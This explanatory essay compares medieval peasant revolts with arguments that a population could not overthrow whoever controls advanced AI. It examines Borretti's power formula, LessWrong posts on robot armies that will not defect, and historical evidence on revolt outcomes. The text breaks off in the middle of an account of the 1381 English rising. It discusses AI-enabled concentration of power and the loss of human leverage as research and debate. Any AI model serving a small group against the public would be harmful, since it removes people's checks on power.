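# Why peasant revolts rarely overthrew medieval lords, and what that says about power over advanced AI

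## What is being compared, and what is the claim?

Peasant revolts were uprisings by people who worked the land against those who held rights over it, and often over the peasants themselves. They occurred in many farming societies, and in medieval Europe they rarely drove the lords from power. Some writers on artificial intelligence compare that history to a possible future in which a few people control machines that can do the work and the fighting. These writers argue that everyone else would be in a peasant's position or a worse one, and could not remove the people in charge.

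Medieval serfs are the main historical case, but the comparison also includes slaves and the helots, who farmed for the citizens of ancient Sparta. All of them had to work for, or pay, a superior who controlled their land, movement or persons. Together they can be called a "dependent labour class".

### How lordship worked

A serf was a peasant legally bound to a lord, who owed dues or labour and could not leave without the lord's consent. The lord might be a knight, an earl or a church body such as an abbey. Bailey (2014), in *The Decline of Serfdom and its Historical Significance*, stresses that the tie was hereditary, unlike an ordinary contract, and that it put the serf under the lord's jurisdiction. About half of England's rural people were serfs around 1300, and English sources usually call them villeins. In some European countries serfdom lasted into the mid-nineteenth century.

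Lordship operated through the manor, an estate divided between the demesne, which the lord managed himself, and land that tenants farmed. Raven (2025), in *Servile migration and seigniorial reaction in England*, studies Great Waltham and High Easter, two Essex manors that belonged to the earls of Hereford and Essex. In 1328, tenants held 71 per cent of Great Waltham's 3,187 cultivated acres. A tenant with thirty acres on unfree terms owed the lord five stints of unpaid labour, called "works", each week, and seven a week at the peak of the harvest.

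Villeins owed their lords more than labour. Butler (2019), in *How to tell a Serf from a Slave in Medieval England*, lists cash rent, rents in cheese, ale or pork, and an annual tax called tallage. Families paid a fine when a daughter married, and the lord took the best animal when a tenant died. Villeins also paid for licences to send a child to school, fish in a nearby stream or collect firewood. Butler draws on the historian Alice Rio to distinguish serfdom from slavery, which mainly denied people rights, whereas serfdom charged them for rights.

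In practice the difference could be small. In 1357 a royal writ ordered the release of William atte Ree, whom the abbey of Waltham Holy Cross had imprisoned. The abbey's bailiff refused, replying that William was the abbot's hereditary serf and had been rebellious. The abbey refused a second writ too, and reported that William was in chains. It also took thirty acres he had bought. Butler found the case among writs sheriffs had sent back unexecuted.

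A serf had few places to take a complaint, because the king's courts applied the common law, which was the law of free people. He could defend a title to land, or contest his own status, only in the lord's private court, as *The Decline of Serfdom in Late Medieval England* (2014) explains, and in theory the lord could seize the land at will. But tenants helped run these courts. They served as jurors and officers, reported offences, collected rents and organised the labour services. Gibbs (2023), in *Political Peasants?*, argues that villagers did this willingly and used the court for their own ends, such as keeping ditches clear and stopping neighbours from lighting fires in houses without proper chimneys. The same few men tended to hold office repeatedly. So a lord's authority depended on the cooperation of some of his tenants.

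Historians agree that lords lived on what they took from peasants, but disagree about how much they took. Gibbs sets out the dispute in the chapter *Manorial Officeholding and Unfreedom*. An older school treats serfdom as a means of extracting income from peasants, with the amount depending on the relative strength of the two sides. Revisionists answer that custom fixed many of the payments, and that some villeins may have paid less than free tenants did on the open market. Butler doubts that unfreedom was ever much of a bargain, since serfs who bought land instead of their freedom may have had lords who would not sell them their freedom.

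Control over movement mattered because a tenant who can leave can bargain. A villein living elsewhere with permission owed the lord a yearly payment, on the Essex manors often just a capon (a castrated cockerel). Anyone who left without permission became a fugitive and risked losing any land and goods left behind. Exit, meaning escape from a ruler's demands by moving to a town, another lord or free land, was therefore illegal, but lords found it hard to stop. In 1353 the court for the two manors named twelve serfs as absent without leave. Raven finds only two who came back to pay, one after four years and the other after seven. Officials knew that John Sigor was living five miles from Great Waltham, but two years of orders for his arrest achieved nothing. These cases date from just after the Black Death, which had killed 30 to 50 per cent of the population and left land empty, so fugitives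 had unusually good places to go.

Force and need held the arrangement together. Lords had the right to bear arms and villeins did not. Devereaux, in *Life, Work, Death and the Peasant, Part IVc*, calculates the need for pre-modern farming families in general. The smallest of his model households needs about 1,190 kilograms of wheat, or its equivalent, to subsist for a year, but with good yields its own 3.8 acres grow only about 541. It has enough labour to farm some thirty acres. The big landowner has land but does no farming himself, so the family works his fields, commonly for half the crop, or gives him labour in return for land. Serfs also looked to the lord for protection and justice, and he got food, money and work from them.

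Lords and peasants needed each other, but not equally. A household without land might starve within the year, while a lord who lost one household had others, at least when people were plentiful. He was in real trouble only if many households stopped working or paying at once. That possibility is central to leverage, which in the AI argument means the ability to harm rulers by withholding work, taxes, obedience or military service, or by using force.

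### What a revolt could win

A revolt can fail in its largest aim and still change something, so it helps to separate three levels of success. The lowest is a concession, in which the rulers stay in power but drop a tax, reduce a due or recognise a right. The middle level is emancipation, in which the rebels are freed from bondage but the ruling class survives. The highest is overthrow, in which the rulers lose power over the territory.

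A peasant revolt could win a concession, emancipation or the overthrow of the lord. At an imaginary abbey, the villagers win a concession if a riot persuades the abbot to ask for five works a week at harvest instead of seven. They win emancipation if he frees every villein on the estate but goes on collecting rent from them as free tenants. Overthrow means that there is no longer an abbot to pay. One historian may count the riot that won the concession as a success, while another, who means overthrow, may count it as a defeat, and both would be right. How often revolts reached each level is an empirical question, and "peasant revolts failed" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies which level they failed to reach.

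The AI argument is mainly about overthrow, but the lower levels also matter. Rulers may grant concessions because they fear something worse, so a ruler with nothing to fear has one less reason to grant them.

### The argument about AI

Borretti (2026), in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, makes the comparison with peasants directly. Borretti notes that today workers can sabotage a factory, lorry drivers can halt an economy by striking, and police can stand back while a protest topples a government. However rich or well armed the powerful are, they need other people's work, which puts some limit on what they can do to those people. AI that ran the factories, drove the lorries and fought the wars would remove both the need and the limit.

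Borretti's argument does not depend on mass unemployment. Even if people moved into jobs where customers want a human being, such as therapy, personal training or craft brewing, they would still lose their leverage over the state, because a strike by every podcaster, for example, would cause little disruption.

Borretti then tries to say what power consists of. A group is "empowered", on this account, if it has a say in the political order of the state it lives in. A first attempt at a formula makes power equal to violence plus coordination. That fits armed elites but not the voters of modern democracies, who have a say without threatening to fight for it. Borretti's explanation is that they do all the work and could stop. The revised formula is:

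Power ⇔ (Violence ∨ Work) ∧ Coordination

A group has power if and only if its members can act together and can either fight or withhold work that the state needs. The formula gives these results for the groups the essay discusses.

| Group | Violence or necessary work | Coordination | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medieval peasants | Yes: they grew the food | No: they were poor, illiterate and dispersed | No |
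| Citizens of industrial democracies | Yes: they do the work | Yes: they are literate, urban and in touch | Yes |
| Soviet citizens | Yes: they did the work | No: the state watched and censored communication | No |
| People after advanced AI | No: machines work and fight | Yes in principle, unless AI surveillance prevents it | No |

Borretti calls people after AI the "dual" of medieval peasants, because peasants had leverage but could not organise to use it, while people after AI could organise but would have no leverage. The table's last entry on coordination is uncertain because the essay gives two answers. It describes people after AI as being in constant communication, but it also predicts surveillance so cheap that the state could assign a machine analyst to every citizen. Under that surveillance, people would have neither leverage nor the ability to organise.

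The formula combines two claims. The first is that leverage and coordination together are enough for power, and the second is that a group without leverage has no power. The conclusion about AI depends only on the second. If historians found a well-organised peasant army that grew the food, carried weapons and still lost, the formula would be wrong, but the prediction about AI would be unaffected.

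The account of medieval peasants is too simple. Villagers who staffed a manor court had regular practice in collective business, and Gibbs notes that manorial officers played a crucial part as rebels in the English rising of 1381. The Essex runaways also fit the account badly. They caused an earl losses one at a time, with little sign of coordination beyond their own families and no say in politics. The formula is about power over the political order, so it is a theory of overthrow and explains little about the terms a person can get by being scarce and walking away.

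A more serious weakness for the AI argument is that the formula includes only two kinds of leverage, violence and work. Borretti raises the case of priests, who had power but neither fought nor farmed, and sets it aside, remarking that the formula is not a complete theory of politics. But the inference from "no violence and no work" to "no power" holds only if the list is complete. If a group can also draw power from law, its standing with officials or quarrels among the rulers, losing the capacity for violence and work may weaken it without making it helpless.

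Borretti raises similar objections in the essay, giving reasons the prediction might fail even if powerful AI arrives. The first is institutional inertia, since too many people with jobs and guns may want the present system to continue. The second is that human and machine abilities may stay different enough for people to remain necessary. Borretti also considers the objection that countries have tended to become freer as employment shifted into services, and answers that the people who still do material work protect everyone else. France's economy is about 80 per cent services, yet strikers in the remaining 20 per cent can still paralyse the country. Borretti dislikes this answer because it is hard to falsify, as it allows democracies to look perfectly healthy until machines take over the last of the material jobs.

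A companion essay, *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, applies the same test to the rich. It argues that shareholders in AI companies would do no necessary work and command no troops, so a government at war could take their assets and the machines would keep running. Officials would lose power next, because people are slower than the systems they supervise, and states that leave more decisions to AI would beat states that do not. The population ends up as "self-made helots". In this report, "controllers of advanced AI" are whoever gives the orders that the most capable systems follow, which can mean heads of government, company leaders or both. The claim that the public could not overthrow them does not imply that they are safe from one another or from their own machines.

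*The benevolence of the butcher* made much the same argument in April 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. The title alludes to Adam Smith's remark that we get our dinner from the butcher's self-interest, not his kindness. According to the post, industrial machines multiplied the value of each worker's labour by hundreds or thousands, but "a thousand times zero is zero," so owners and workers still needed each other. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever a person can, would replace the workers. The post imagines 10,000 people who own all the AGI and the robots, and who could trade among themselves and leave everyone else to fend for themselves.

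On those assumptions, the post calls both classic forms of resistance pointless. Strikes fail because nobody wants the labour that the strikers withhold. Riots and revolts fail because a robot army will not hesitate to shoot and will not turn on its master out of sympathy. The point about robots concerns defection, when soldiers, officials or members of the elite refuse orders or change sides. The author explained in the comments that the scenario assumes AI at or slightly below human level, good enough to work and fight but still controllable. One of the post's possible remedies is to divide a cryptographic key among all citizens, so that no order could reach the machines without broad consent.

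A contributor to the same forum has since argued that the likelihood of dislodging an unjust power structure goes to zero after AGI. The contributor describes revolution as a kind of swarming, in which the first bullets hit part of an unarmed crowd and the rest reach the soldiers before they can reload. Other guards see that the regime may fall and join the rebels, which makes its fall more likely and leads more guards to defect. Drones would prevent both the swarming and the defections, because a hundred new ones can replace each one the crowd destroys, and none will defect out of concern for neighbours in the crowd.

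### Two claims and two arguments

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment below *The benevolence of the butcher*. He agreed that labour will probably have no economic value in the long run, but argued that states collect taxes under threat of force and do not depend on the benevolence of companies, and that voters in a democracy keep formal power over the state. He granted that the possibility of revolution or a coup is an important check on governments today, and that governing would be harder without it, but he was not sure that the situation would differ in kind. He thought the task was to create formal checks to replace those that now exist only because armies are made up of people, so that an army nominally working for the voters actually does.

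This disagreement depends on how much the argument is supposed to prove. The strong claim is that a population that depends on the controllers of advanced AI could never overthrow them, and the weak claim is that doing so would be much harder than overthrowing any past ruling class. The forum post that puts the likelihood at zero makes the strong claim, and so does *The benevolence of the butcher* when it calls revolts pointless. Borretti makes a conditional version of the strong claim, that people will have no way to withdraw their consent if AI takes over the necessary work and the fighting. That condition may never be met.

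Other writers make a claim closer to the weak one. Jain, in *The Great Compression*, explicitly compares an AI-based order to feudalism and suggests that it "may prove uniquely resistant to revolution". Qureshi, introducing a podcast interview with Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, reports Hadshar's view that law, elections, public pressure and the threat of strikes could all formally remain but stop having much effect. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) shares the underlying premise that institutions have served people's interests because they needed people to take part.

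The two claims need different evidence. The word "never" in the strong claim covers every set of controllers, every succession crisis and every blunder, so one credible route to overthrow is enough to defeat it. The weak claim can survive several such routes if they are narrow, but it requires a demanding comparison with "any past ruling class", including some that lasted for centuries. The strong claim also depends more on how completely AI replaces people. If a tenth of the necessary work still required people, those workers could strike, which would undermine the strong claim, though the weak one might well remain true.

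There are also two arguments for these claims, which people often confuse. The argument from the record is that peasant revolts failed, and people under the controllers of advanced AI would resemble peasants, so their revolts would fail too. On LessWrong it has appeared in little more than a sentence, with a link to a list of peasant revolts as evidence. The argument from mechanism is that some revolts succeeded because rulers needed their subjects' work, because the rebels could fight, or because soldiers changed sides. On this view, AI would give rulers substitutes for the workers and the soldiers, so revolts could no longer succeed in these ways.

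These arguments support each other less well than one might expect. If peasants grew all the food and still practically never won anything, as the first argument requires, then growing it gave them very little leverage, and losing that leverage to machines would change very little. AI could take away substantial leverage if a fair number of revolts succeeded through strikes, flight or mutiny, but those successes would weaken the argument from the record. Borretti's formula illustrates the problem, since it attributes the peasants' failures to illiteracy and distance. People with telephones have neither problem, so if they fail it will be for another reason, and the peasants' defeats are poor evidence about them.

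This is why the argument from mechanism can hold even if the argument from the record fails. If historians found that peasants had overthrown their lords in half of all attempts, that would refute the argument from the record but not the argument from mechanism, which concerns a difference between past rulers and future ones. Successful revolts against past rulers do not show that revolts would succeed against rulers who lack the weakness those revolts exploited.

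This independence requires the argument from mechanism to rest on its own premises, which no count of medieval revolts can establish. AI systems must be able to replace the soldiers, workers and officials on whom rulers now depend, the systems must obey, and people outside the ruling group must have no other source of leverage. History is still useful because it shows which kinds of pressure worked on rulers in the past, and people lose nothing when AI takes away a kind that never won anything.

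## How often did peasant revolts succeed?

Guy Fourquin, a French historian who published a study of medieval uprisings in 1972, wrote that the medieval insurgent "never tasted" victory and that revolt "led only to repression and not to revolution". Cohn (2019), in *The topography of medieval popular protest*, quotes these lines to dispute them.

Fourquin defined rebellion as the complete overthrow of a society's foundations, and he held that this was impossible before the French Revolution. By that standard, no medieval revolt could count as a success, whatever it achieved. Marc Boone, a historian of Flanders, suggests a political motive for the definition in an essay in *Rivolte urbane e rivolte contadine nell'Europa del Trecento*, edited by Bourin, Cherubini and Pinto (2008). He thinks that the French politics of May 1968 influenced Fourquin's book, and that Fourquin avoided even the word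 "revolution" to keep Marxist recipes out of medieval history. A political motive does not make the definition wrong, but the claim that revolt led only to repression is factual, and historians can check it by counting cases.

### Cohn's 1,112 revolts

In *Lust for Liberty* (2006), the historian Samuel Cohn assembled 1,112 incidents of popular protest in Italy, France and Flanders between 1200 and 1425. He found most of them in published chronicles, and also used royal letters of remission, which are pardons that often retell the offence, and a small number of archival registers. He included incidents in which ordinary people acted together against their social superiors, whether or not they used violence, and left out quarrels within the elite. In the 2019 article, he also distinguishes revolts, which show evidence of planning, negotiation and stated or implied demands, from riots.

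In another essay in the volume that Bourin and colleagues edited, Cohn reports that 726 of the 1,012 revolts he had traced in chronicles and memoirs either petered out without repression or succeeded. He calls this 70 per cent, though it is nearer 72.

That is enough to refute the claim about repression, but it is much weaker evidence of victory. The 726 include both revolts that won something and revolts that won nothing but went unpunished, and Cohn's essay does not separate them. A crowd that shouted outside the town hall and went home is counted with one that threw out the government. It would therefore be a misreading to say that 70 per cent of medieval revolts succeeded, and the share that won something could be a good deal lower.

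Some revolts won a lot. In Bologna in 1289, servants and apprentices known as the "trouserless" accused the city's chief magistrate of corruption, attacked his palace, drove him out and forced the city to choose a replacement they liked. In Naples in 1374, commoners fought the nobles who had taken over two districts and made them share power. Cohn writes of hundreds of uprisings that overthrew a ruling class or won fundamental constitutional changes, such as citizenship and a share in government for artisans.

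Whether a revolt counts as a success also depends on when historians judge it. In 1382 the journeymen of Rouen destroyed the charters that gave the monks of Saint-Ouen their rights over the city, and made notaries draw up new ones in the commune's favour. The revolt looked successful until about five weeks later, when Charles VI of France marched in, executed the leaders and abolished the commune's ancient rights. The wool workers of Florence, the Ciompi, took power in July 1378 and won guilds of their own, but by January 1382 the old families had destroyed the workers' guild halls and restored the old regime.

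Reviewers have doubts about the method. One sceptical review of the book, *07.01.14, Cohn, Lust for Liberty*, objects to the heavy reliance on chroniclers and to claims about archives that lack specific references, and complains that "the identity of each rebellion melts away". Zannini (2023), reviewing Cohn's sequel, *Popular Protest and Ideals of Democracy in Late Renaissance Italy*, regrets that it neither lists the protests nor explicitly states its criteria for selecting them. Without such a list, nobody else can recode the cases. That is a limitation for a figure as important as 726, although the figure would have to be very wrong for Fourquin's "only" to be true.

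### Peasants against lords

Cohn's rebels were mostly townspeople, which is a more serious problem for anyone interested in serfs. He classes only 60 of the 1,112 revolts as peasant revolts, including mixed risings of town and country such as those in Flanders. Peasants fought their lords in only ten. Cohn's later article, *Forms of popular protest and notions of democracy in Italy* (2023), puts the number of peasant revolts at 57. According to the publisher's description of *Lust for Liberty*, over 90 per cent of the uprisings set ordinary people against the state, in disputes over political rights.

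Peasant revolts are too few for the overall success rate to show how often they succeeded. Assuming all 60 are among the 1,012 revolts with known endings, Cohn's total of 726 successes is compatible with any success rate for peasants, from zero to 100 per cent. The success rate for the other 952 revolts would be 76 per cent if every peasant revolt ended in repression and 70 per cent if none did. The overall rate is even less informative about the ten revolts against lords, which are a smaller share of the total.

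According to the sceptical review, Cohn finds that most of the peasant revolts in the set were tax revolts against city governments or monarchies, not revolts against lordship, and that the rebels were often people of middling means allied with feudal lords. Italian peasants could not expect much from urban revolutions either. Within two days of taking power, the Ciompi ordered all country people to leave Florence, and when few did, the new government threatened to execute those who stayed. In 1382 armed peasants helped bring down the artisans' regime.

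Townspeople also had an advantage over most serfs because their rulers worked nearby. The Ciompi walked to the town hall from parishes around the edge of the city, and they knew the building's weakest spot. A serf could do something similar to an abbey, but hardly to an earl with manors in several counties.

Cohn's work therefore shows that medieval rulers often gave way to people who could assemble in large numbers near the seat of government, or left them unpunished, but not that serfs could make lords do the same. Defenders of the older view could even cite the ten cases as support, since peasants in three regions may have fought their lords only ten times in 225 years because they knew they would lose.

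A different explanation, suggested by evidence from England, is that resistance to lords usually took forms that don't look like revolts, so a count of risings can easily miss it. Cohn's set leaves England out, but his essay in the 2008 volume surveys it. Historians searching the manorial records have found little collective action before the 1370s beyond reluctance to obey and refusal to pay rent, nearly always confined to one lordship. In 1350 the villeins of Meaux Abbey in Yorkshire rose against the monks. In 1377 peasants in at least forty villages across Wiltshire, Surrey, Sussex and Devon refused to work their lords' fields.

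The peasants' share of protests also depends on the period and on what the compiler leaves out. For Italy between 1494 and 1559, Cohn counts peasants in 86 of 751 protests, or 11.5 per cent. Many of the peasant risings of the 1520s were attacks on soldiers billeted in the villages. Zannini notes that Cohn's study does not seem to include the violence at Udine in 1511, which set off numerous peasant revolts against feudal lords. With so few peasant protests in the count, a few omissions like this would change their share a lot.

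### Tax rates in Japan

*Constraining the Samurai* (2018) tests whether peasants who revolted gained anything from their rulers in Japan under the Tokugawa regime (1603 to 1868). Japan had nearly 300 semi-autonomous domains, each under a samurai ruler who taxed the rice crop. By the end of the period, rulers took 70 per cent of the yield in some domains and only 15 per cent in others.

Japan suits the question because two of the usual explanations for high taxes were largely absent. There were no foreign or domestic wars to pay for, and the regime made similar fiscal demands on all the domain rulers. The study compiles new data on peasant actions ranging from petitions to insurrections, including collective flight, in which villagers left the domain together. It tests whether domains that experienced these actions later had lower tax rates. Large rebellions and collective flight were associated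 with lower rates, and the study concludes that "the more complacent fail to win concessions".

The study was designed to explain the gap between 15 and 70 per cent, which is not an estimate of how much rebellions lowered taxes. Other differences between domains could account for part of the association. A mountainous domain might be hard to tax and easy to flee, and a weak ruler might collect little and also fail to prevent rebellions. Either would produce low taxes alongside unrest even if the unrest achieved nothing. But heavy taxes probably provoked rebellions, which would tend to hide a real effect, since the rebellious domains would have started with higher rates. Measuring the tax rate after the rebellion helps establish the order of events, but the association is still not experimental evidence that rebellions lowered taxes.

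If this interpretation is right, Japanese peasants won concessions, but the samurai continued to rule and tax them. The results include flight as well as rebellion, which fits the English evidence that leaving gave peasants a way to bargain. Neither finding shows how likely peasants were to overthrow their rulers.

### What the databases record

Historians now have far larger collections than Cohn's. The Historical Social Conflict Database (HiSCoD) contains about 21,000 episodes from roughly 1000 to 1870, most of them in France and England. Its threshold is low, since an event counts if at least three people from different families used or threatened violence against another group or an authority, or attacked property that symbolised one. *The Jean Nicolas Database* (Gay 2025) lists fields for the type of event, the date and place, the number and sex of the participants, the sources and who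 compiled the entry, but none for who won.

HiSCoD's categories also make some of the most relevant conflicts easy to miss. The compilers classed disputes over payments to lords as "tax riots" rather than feudal conflict, so a search for feudal conflict alone would leave out peasants who refused to pay their dues.

About 40 per cent of HiSCoD comes from a survey that the historian Jean Nicolas ran from the early 1980s until 1999, mostly with unpaid help from university staff and their students. Gay has now published the full survey, which covers 8,516 French rebellions between 1661 and 1789 and has 284 variables on matters such as the participants, the forms of violence and the legal consequences. The variables on legal consequences come closest to recording outcomes, but they don't show whether a revolt succeeded, since a village could get its tax reduced even if two of its men went to prison.

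Nicolas's definition is also broad. He required violence and at least four people from more than one family, and he included student riots and fights between parishes. Gay warns that this blurs the line between political unrest and ordinary crime, and that coverage varies by region. A success rate for all 8,516 events would mean little, because some of them, such as brawls at festivals, involved no demand that anyone could grant. The database does include scans of the original records, so a patient researcher could select the revolts against lords and record what each one won.

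### A rough tally

Without such coding, a small example can at least show how much the answer depends on how success is defined. The table below is a rough tally of ten late medieval European revolts of the kind found in public lists such as Wikipedia's. It gives the highest level each revolt reached, even briefly, and the level that lasted.

| Revolt | Highest level reached | What lasted |
|---|---|---|
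| Flanders, 1323–28 | Overthrow: rebels expelled the count's officials from much of the county | Nothing |
| Estonia, 1343–45 | Overthrow: rebels killed or drove out lords in one province for some weeks | Nothing |
| France, 1358 | None | Nothing |
| England, 1381 | Emancipation: the king granted charters of freedom, then revoked them | Concession: the government gave up the poll tax |
| Sweden, 1434–36 | Overthrow: the king lost control of the country | Overthrow of the king, but not of the nobles |
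| Transylvania, 1437–38 | Concession: nobles agreed to lower dues and free movement | Nothing |
| Kent, 1450 | None | Nothing |
| Catalonia, 1462–86 | Emancipation | Emancipation, in return for payment |
| Galicia, 1467–69 | Overthrow: rebels demolished castles and many lords fled | Nothing |
| Carinthia, 1478 | None | Nothing |

Between 0 and 70 per cent of the ten revolts in the table succeeded, depending on how success is defined. Seven reached at least one of the three levels at some point, but only three made gains that lasted. Of those three, Sweden and Catalonia won more than a concession, and only Sweden's rebels removed a ruler for good, the king. Sweden's nobility stayed in place, and none of the ten revolts permanently removed the lords.

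These percentages are not reliable estimates. With ten cases, reclassifying one revolt moves the rate by ten points, and several rows are debatable. For example, Kent's rebels in 1450 were not all peasants, and Sweden's peasants were not serfs. The ranking of the outcomes is more reliable than the exact percentages. Brief gains were much more common than lasting ones, and lasting overthrow was very rare or absent, as the older view would predict if "victory" meant removing the lords.

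### Revolts that left no record

Public lists contain the revolts people remember, which are the big ones. Big revolts were also more likely to end in a massacre, because a king had to raise an army to defeat them. If monks quietly stopped requiring some harvest work from their tenants to keep them friendly, that concession would not appear on any list.

The surviving documents have a similar slant. Boone notes that most sources for the Flemish revolts came from churchmen with little sympathy for the rebels or from the authorities who organised the repression afterwards. Failed revolts left records of trials and pardons, while a lord's concession might appear only as an unexplained smaller sum in the next year's accounts. Earlier rural unrest is especially hard to see because, according to Counterfire's *The English peasants revolt gave birth to a revolutionary tradition*, few judicial records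 survive from before the thirteenth century. This article, from a political website, also supposes that sporadic unrest "must have been a constant feature of feudal society", which is a plausible guess about the missing evidence.

These gaps probably make revolts look less successful than they were, but another kind of selection has the opposite effect. Peasants could choose whether to rise, and presumably they rose more often when their chances looked good, so the revolts that happened may have had better prospects than the ones villagers discussed and dropped. In France in 1358, according to letters of remission that Cohn cites, peasants met to decide whether to attack their lords, and sometimes voted against it because their own lord had not been oppressive and had protected them as he should.

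A lord who feared revolt had a reason to treat his tenants better, so the success rate of revolts can understate what tenants gained from the threat of revolt. In a hypothetical group of 100 manors, 30 lords fear trouble and lower the dues before anyone revolts. On 60 manors, the tenants think a revolt is hopeless and keep paying. On the other 10, the tenants revolt, and one revolt succeeds. The success rate is 10 per cent, but tenants on 31 manors have gained something from revolt or the fear of it. Nobody knows the real proportions, and it is hard to tell whether a lord lowered dues out of fear, out of generosity or because tenants were scarce.

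A low success rate could therefore mean that peasants had no leverage, or that they had enough leverage that lords usually gave in before a revolt began.

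## How were the great risings of 1358, 1381 and 1525 defeated?

The Jacquerie in northern France in 1358, the English rising of 1381 and the German Peasants' War of 1524–25 were three of the largest peasant risings in European history, and all three ended in mass killing. How each one lost tests Borretti's view that medieval peasants could not organise. If the rebels organised well and still lost to armoured horsemen, or to a king who broke his promises, better communications would not have saved them.

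### France, 1358

The Jacquerie, named after Jacques Bonhomme, a nickname for a French peasant, followed a collapse in royal authority. In 1356 the English captured King Jean II at the battle of Poitiers, leaving his young heir, the dauphin Charles, to govern. Many commoners blamed the nobles for the defeat. In Paris, Étienne Marcel, the head of the city's merchants, led a reform party against the dauphin, and in February 1358 his followers murdered two marshals in front of Charles. By spring the dauphin and his noble allies were blocking river traffic to Paris and gathering an army.

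On 28 May, country people at Saint-Leu-d'Esserent, on the river Oise north of Paris, attacked a party of nobles and killed nine of them, including the nephew of one of the murdered marshals. The main modern history of the revolt, Firnhaber-Baker's *The Jacquerie of 1358*, concludes that people from several places had gathered for a planned attack, according to a review by Bjerke (2024). The revolt soon spread across the Paris region and Picardy and into Normandy and Champagne. *The Social Constituency of the Jacquerie Revolt of 1358* (Firnhaber-Baker, 2021) estimates that the rebels damaged more than a hundred noble houses and fortresses and killed at least two dozen nobles.

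The rebels had a chain of command. Villages sent representatives to regional assemblies, and most communities elected their own captains. Above them was a general captain, Guillaume Calle (or Cale), who sent and received letters and may have had his own seal. Firnhaber-Baker has identified forty-one leaders, many of them prosperous men with experience as soldiers, notaries or lords' officials. At Jaux, one rebel had the title of an officer who commanded ten men of the local watch, so the rebels there had probably taken over the existing watch. Most villagers attacked targets outside their own village, and one company travelled at least 117 kilometres to a castle in Normandy.

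Much of this information comes from royal pardons, which are imperfect evidence. A pardon cost money, so the poorest rebels rarely got one, and applicants had good reason to claim that others had forced them to take part. But an applicant is unlikely to have invented a command for himself, since the crown considered captains especially guilty.

The pardons also record arguments among the rebels. When the villagers of Chambly received a summons from Calle, they wrote to a royal official to ask whether it was legitimate. Some rebels refused to attack people who were not nobles. One captain recalled that when he told his men not to start fires and to wait for another time, they called him a traitor and wanted to cut off his head.

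Historians have disagreed since the nineteenth century about whether Marcel directed the revolt from Paris. In 1879 Jules Flammermont called such a plot impossible because he believed poverty and drink had left the peasants too stupefied to think. A century later Raymond Cazelles argued that the Parisians had carefully planned the revolt. Aiton (2007), in *'Shame on him who allows them to live'*, treats Paris and the countryside as two separate revolts, partly because royal clerks described them so differently. The Parisians' pardons refer to treason, Marcel and the red and blue hoods his supporters wore, while the country rebels' pardons never mention the hoods and describe a commotion of country people against the nobles.

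Marcel and the Jacques are unlikely to have acted completely separately, though. Of the 161 people whom Firnhaber-Baker links to Marcel's government and its urban allies, 38 also had connections with the Jacquerie. The captain of one village, Bessancourt, left home to hear Marcel's orders. The case of Hue de Sailleville is more ambiguous. He went to see Marcel during the revolt, and said in his pardon that the violence had horrified him and that he wanted advice on how to stop it. Aiton takes this as a sign that Marcel was against the Jacques, whereas Firnhaber-Baker describes Sailleville as holding a commission from Marcel. The alliance was probably real but loose. Cohn notes that as the peasants' defeat approached, Marcel tried to keep the support of other cities by distancing Paris from the violence. He wrote that the Parisians would rather have died than approve of what some of the peasants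 had done.

The two main defeats of the 1358 rising came within about a day of each other. On 9 June, or 10 June by some accounts, a force from Paris attacked the Marché, a fortress at Meaux where the dauphin's wife and daughter were sheltering. Cohn writes that the force's leaders had recruited 300 peasants for the march, although Aiton denies that any Jacques took part. The townspeople welcomed the attackers and fed them. Then a small party of horsemen rode out of the fortress and routed the attackers in the crowded streets, and the nobles burned the town.

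On 10 June Calle's main army faced Charles II, king of Navarre, near Mello. Charles had his own claim to the French throne and had seemed a possible ally for Marcel's party, but he sided with the nobles. A chronicler put the Jacques at 4,000. Charles probably had 1,500 to 2,500 men, some of them English mercenaries. Calle wanted to fall back on Paris, but his men shouted him down, boasting that they were strong enough to fight the gentlemen. They took up a good position on a hillside with archers in front.

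Charles then invited Calle to discuss a truce. Calle went, and Charles's men seized him and later executed him. Without their leader, the peasants broke under a cavalry charge, and the horsemen killed most of them.

Over the following weeks the nobles took revenge on whole villages, burning houses and killing people who had never joined the revolt. On 10 August, ten days after Marcel's enemies murdered him, the dauphin issued a general pardon that covered the Jacques, the Parisians and the nobles who had carried out the reprisals. Prosecuting everyone would have been impossible. The pardon also sent remaining disputes to the royal courts. Bjerke explains that this let the crown gain authority from a revolt it had barely survived. Some nobles held grudges against their peasants into the 1370s.

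The Jacques assembled thousands of men on defensible ground in under two weeks, so poor organisation does not explain their defeat. But they lacked the discipline to retreat when their commander advised it, and nobody else could hold the army together. Bjerke reports that Firnhaber-Baker's book attributes the final failure to weak ties with the towns, which gave way once the nobles struck back. The immediate cause was Calle's trust in a king's invitation, but a victory at Mello would not have ended the war, since the dauphin and his noble allies could have raised another army.

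French peasants could defeat soldiers. In 1359, a band led by Guillaume l'Aloue beat English troops. *Peasants at War in France* (2024), a collection from De Re Militari, a society for medieval military history, includes three chronicle accounts of the fight.

### England, 1381

The English government provoked the rising of 1381 with a poll tax to pay for its war with France. It was the third since 1377, and it charged everyone over fifteen a flat twelve pence. So many people avoided registering that the government sent commissioners to find them. Around the end of May one of the king's officials, John Bampton, summoned villagers to Brentwood in Essex. The men of Fobbing refused to pay any more, and when Bampton tried to arrest their spokesman, the crowd drove him off and killed three of his clerks.

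Kent rose within days. A crowd marched on Rochester Castle to free a man whom a royal courtier had claimed as a runaway serf, and the constable surrendered the castle without a fight. The Kentish rebels seem to have elected Wat Tyler as their leader at Maidstone on 7 June. They entered Canterbury on 10 June and camped at Blackheath, just outside London, on 12 June.

Rebels from Kent, Essex and Hertfordshire converged on London on the same day, 13 June 1381. Cohn agrees with the historian Nicholas Brooks that this cannot have been chance. Court indictments refer to secret meetings before the march, including one at Maidstone organised by a mason, John Cote. Cohn also believes that the rebels must have arranged their crossing of London Bridge in advance with the aldermen who held the keys. That is less certain, because the evidence comes from a court record made a year later, when London's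 leading men were feuding and had reason to blame one another.

Once inside, the rebels chose their targets carefully. They wrecked the Savoy Palace, which belonged to the king's powerful uncle John of Gaunt, and a priory whose head, Robert Hales, was the royal treasurer. At the Savoy they smashed the plate and threw it into the Thames, but stole almost nothing.

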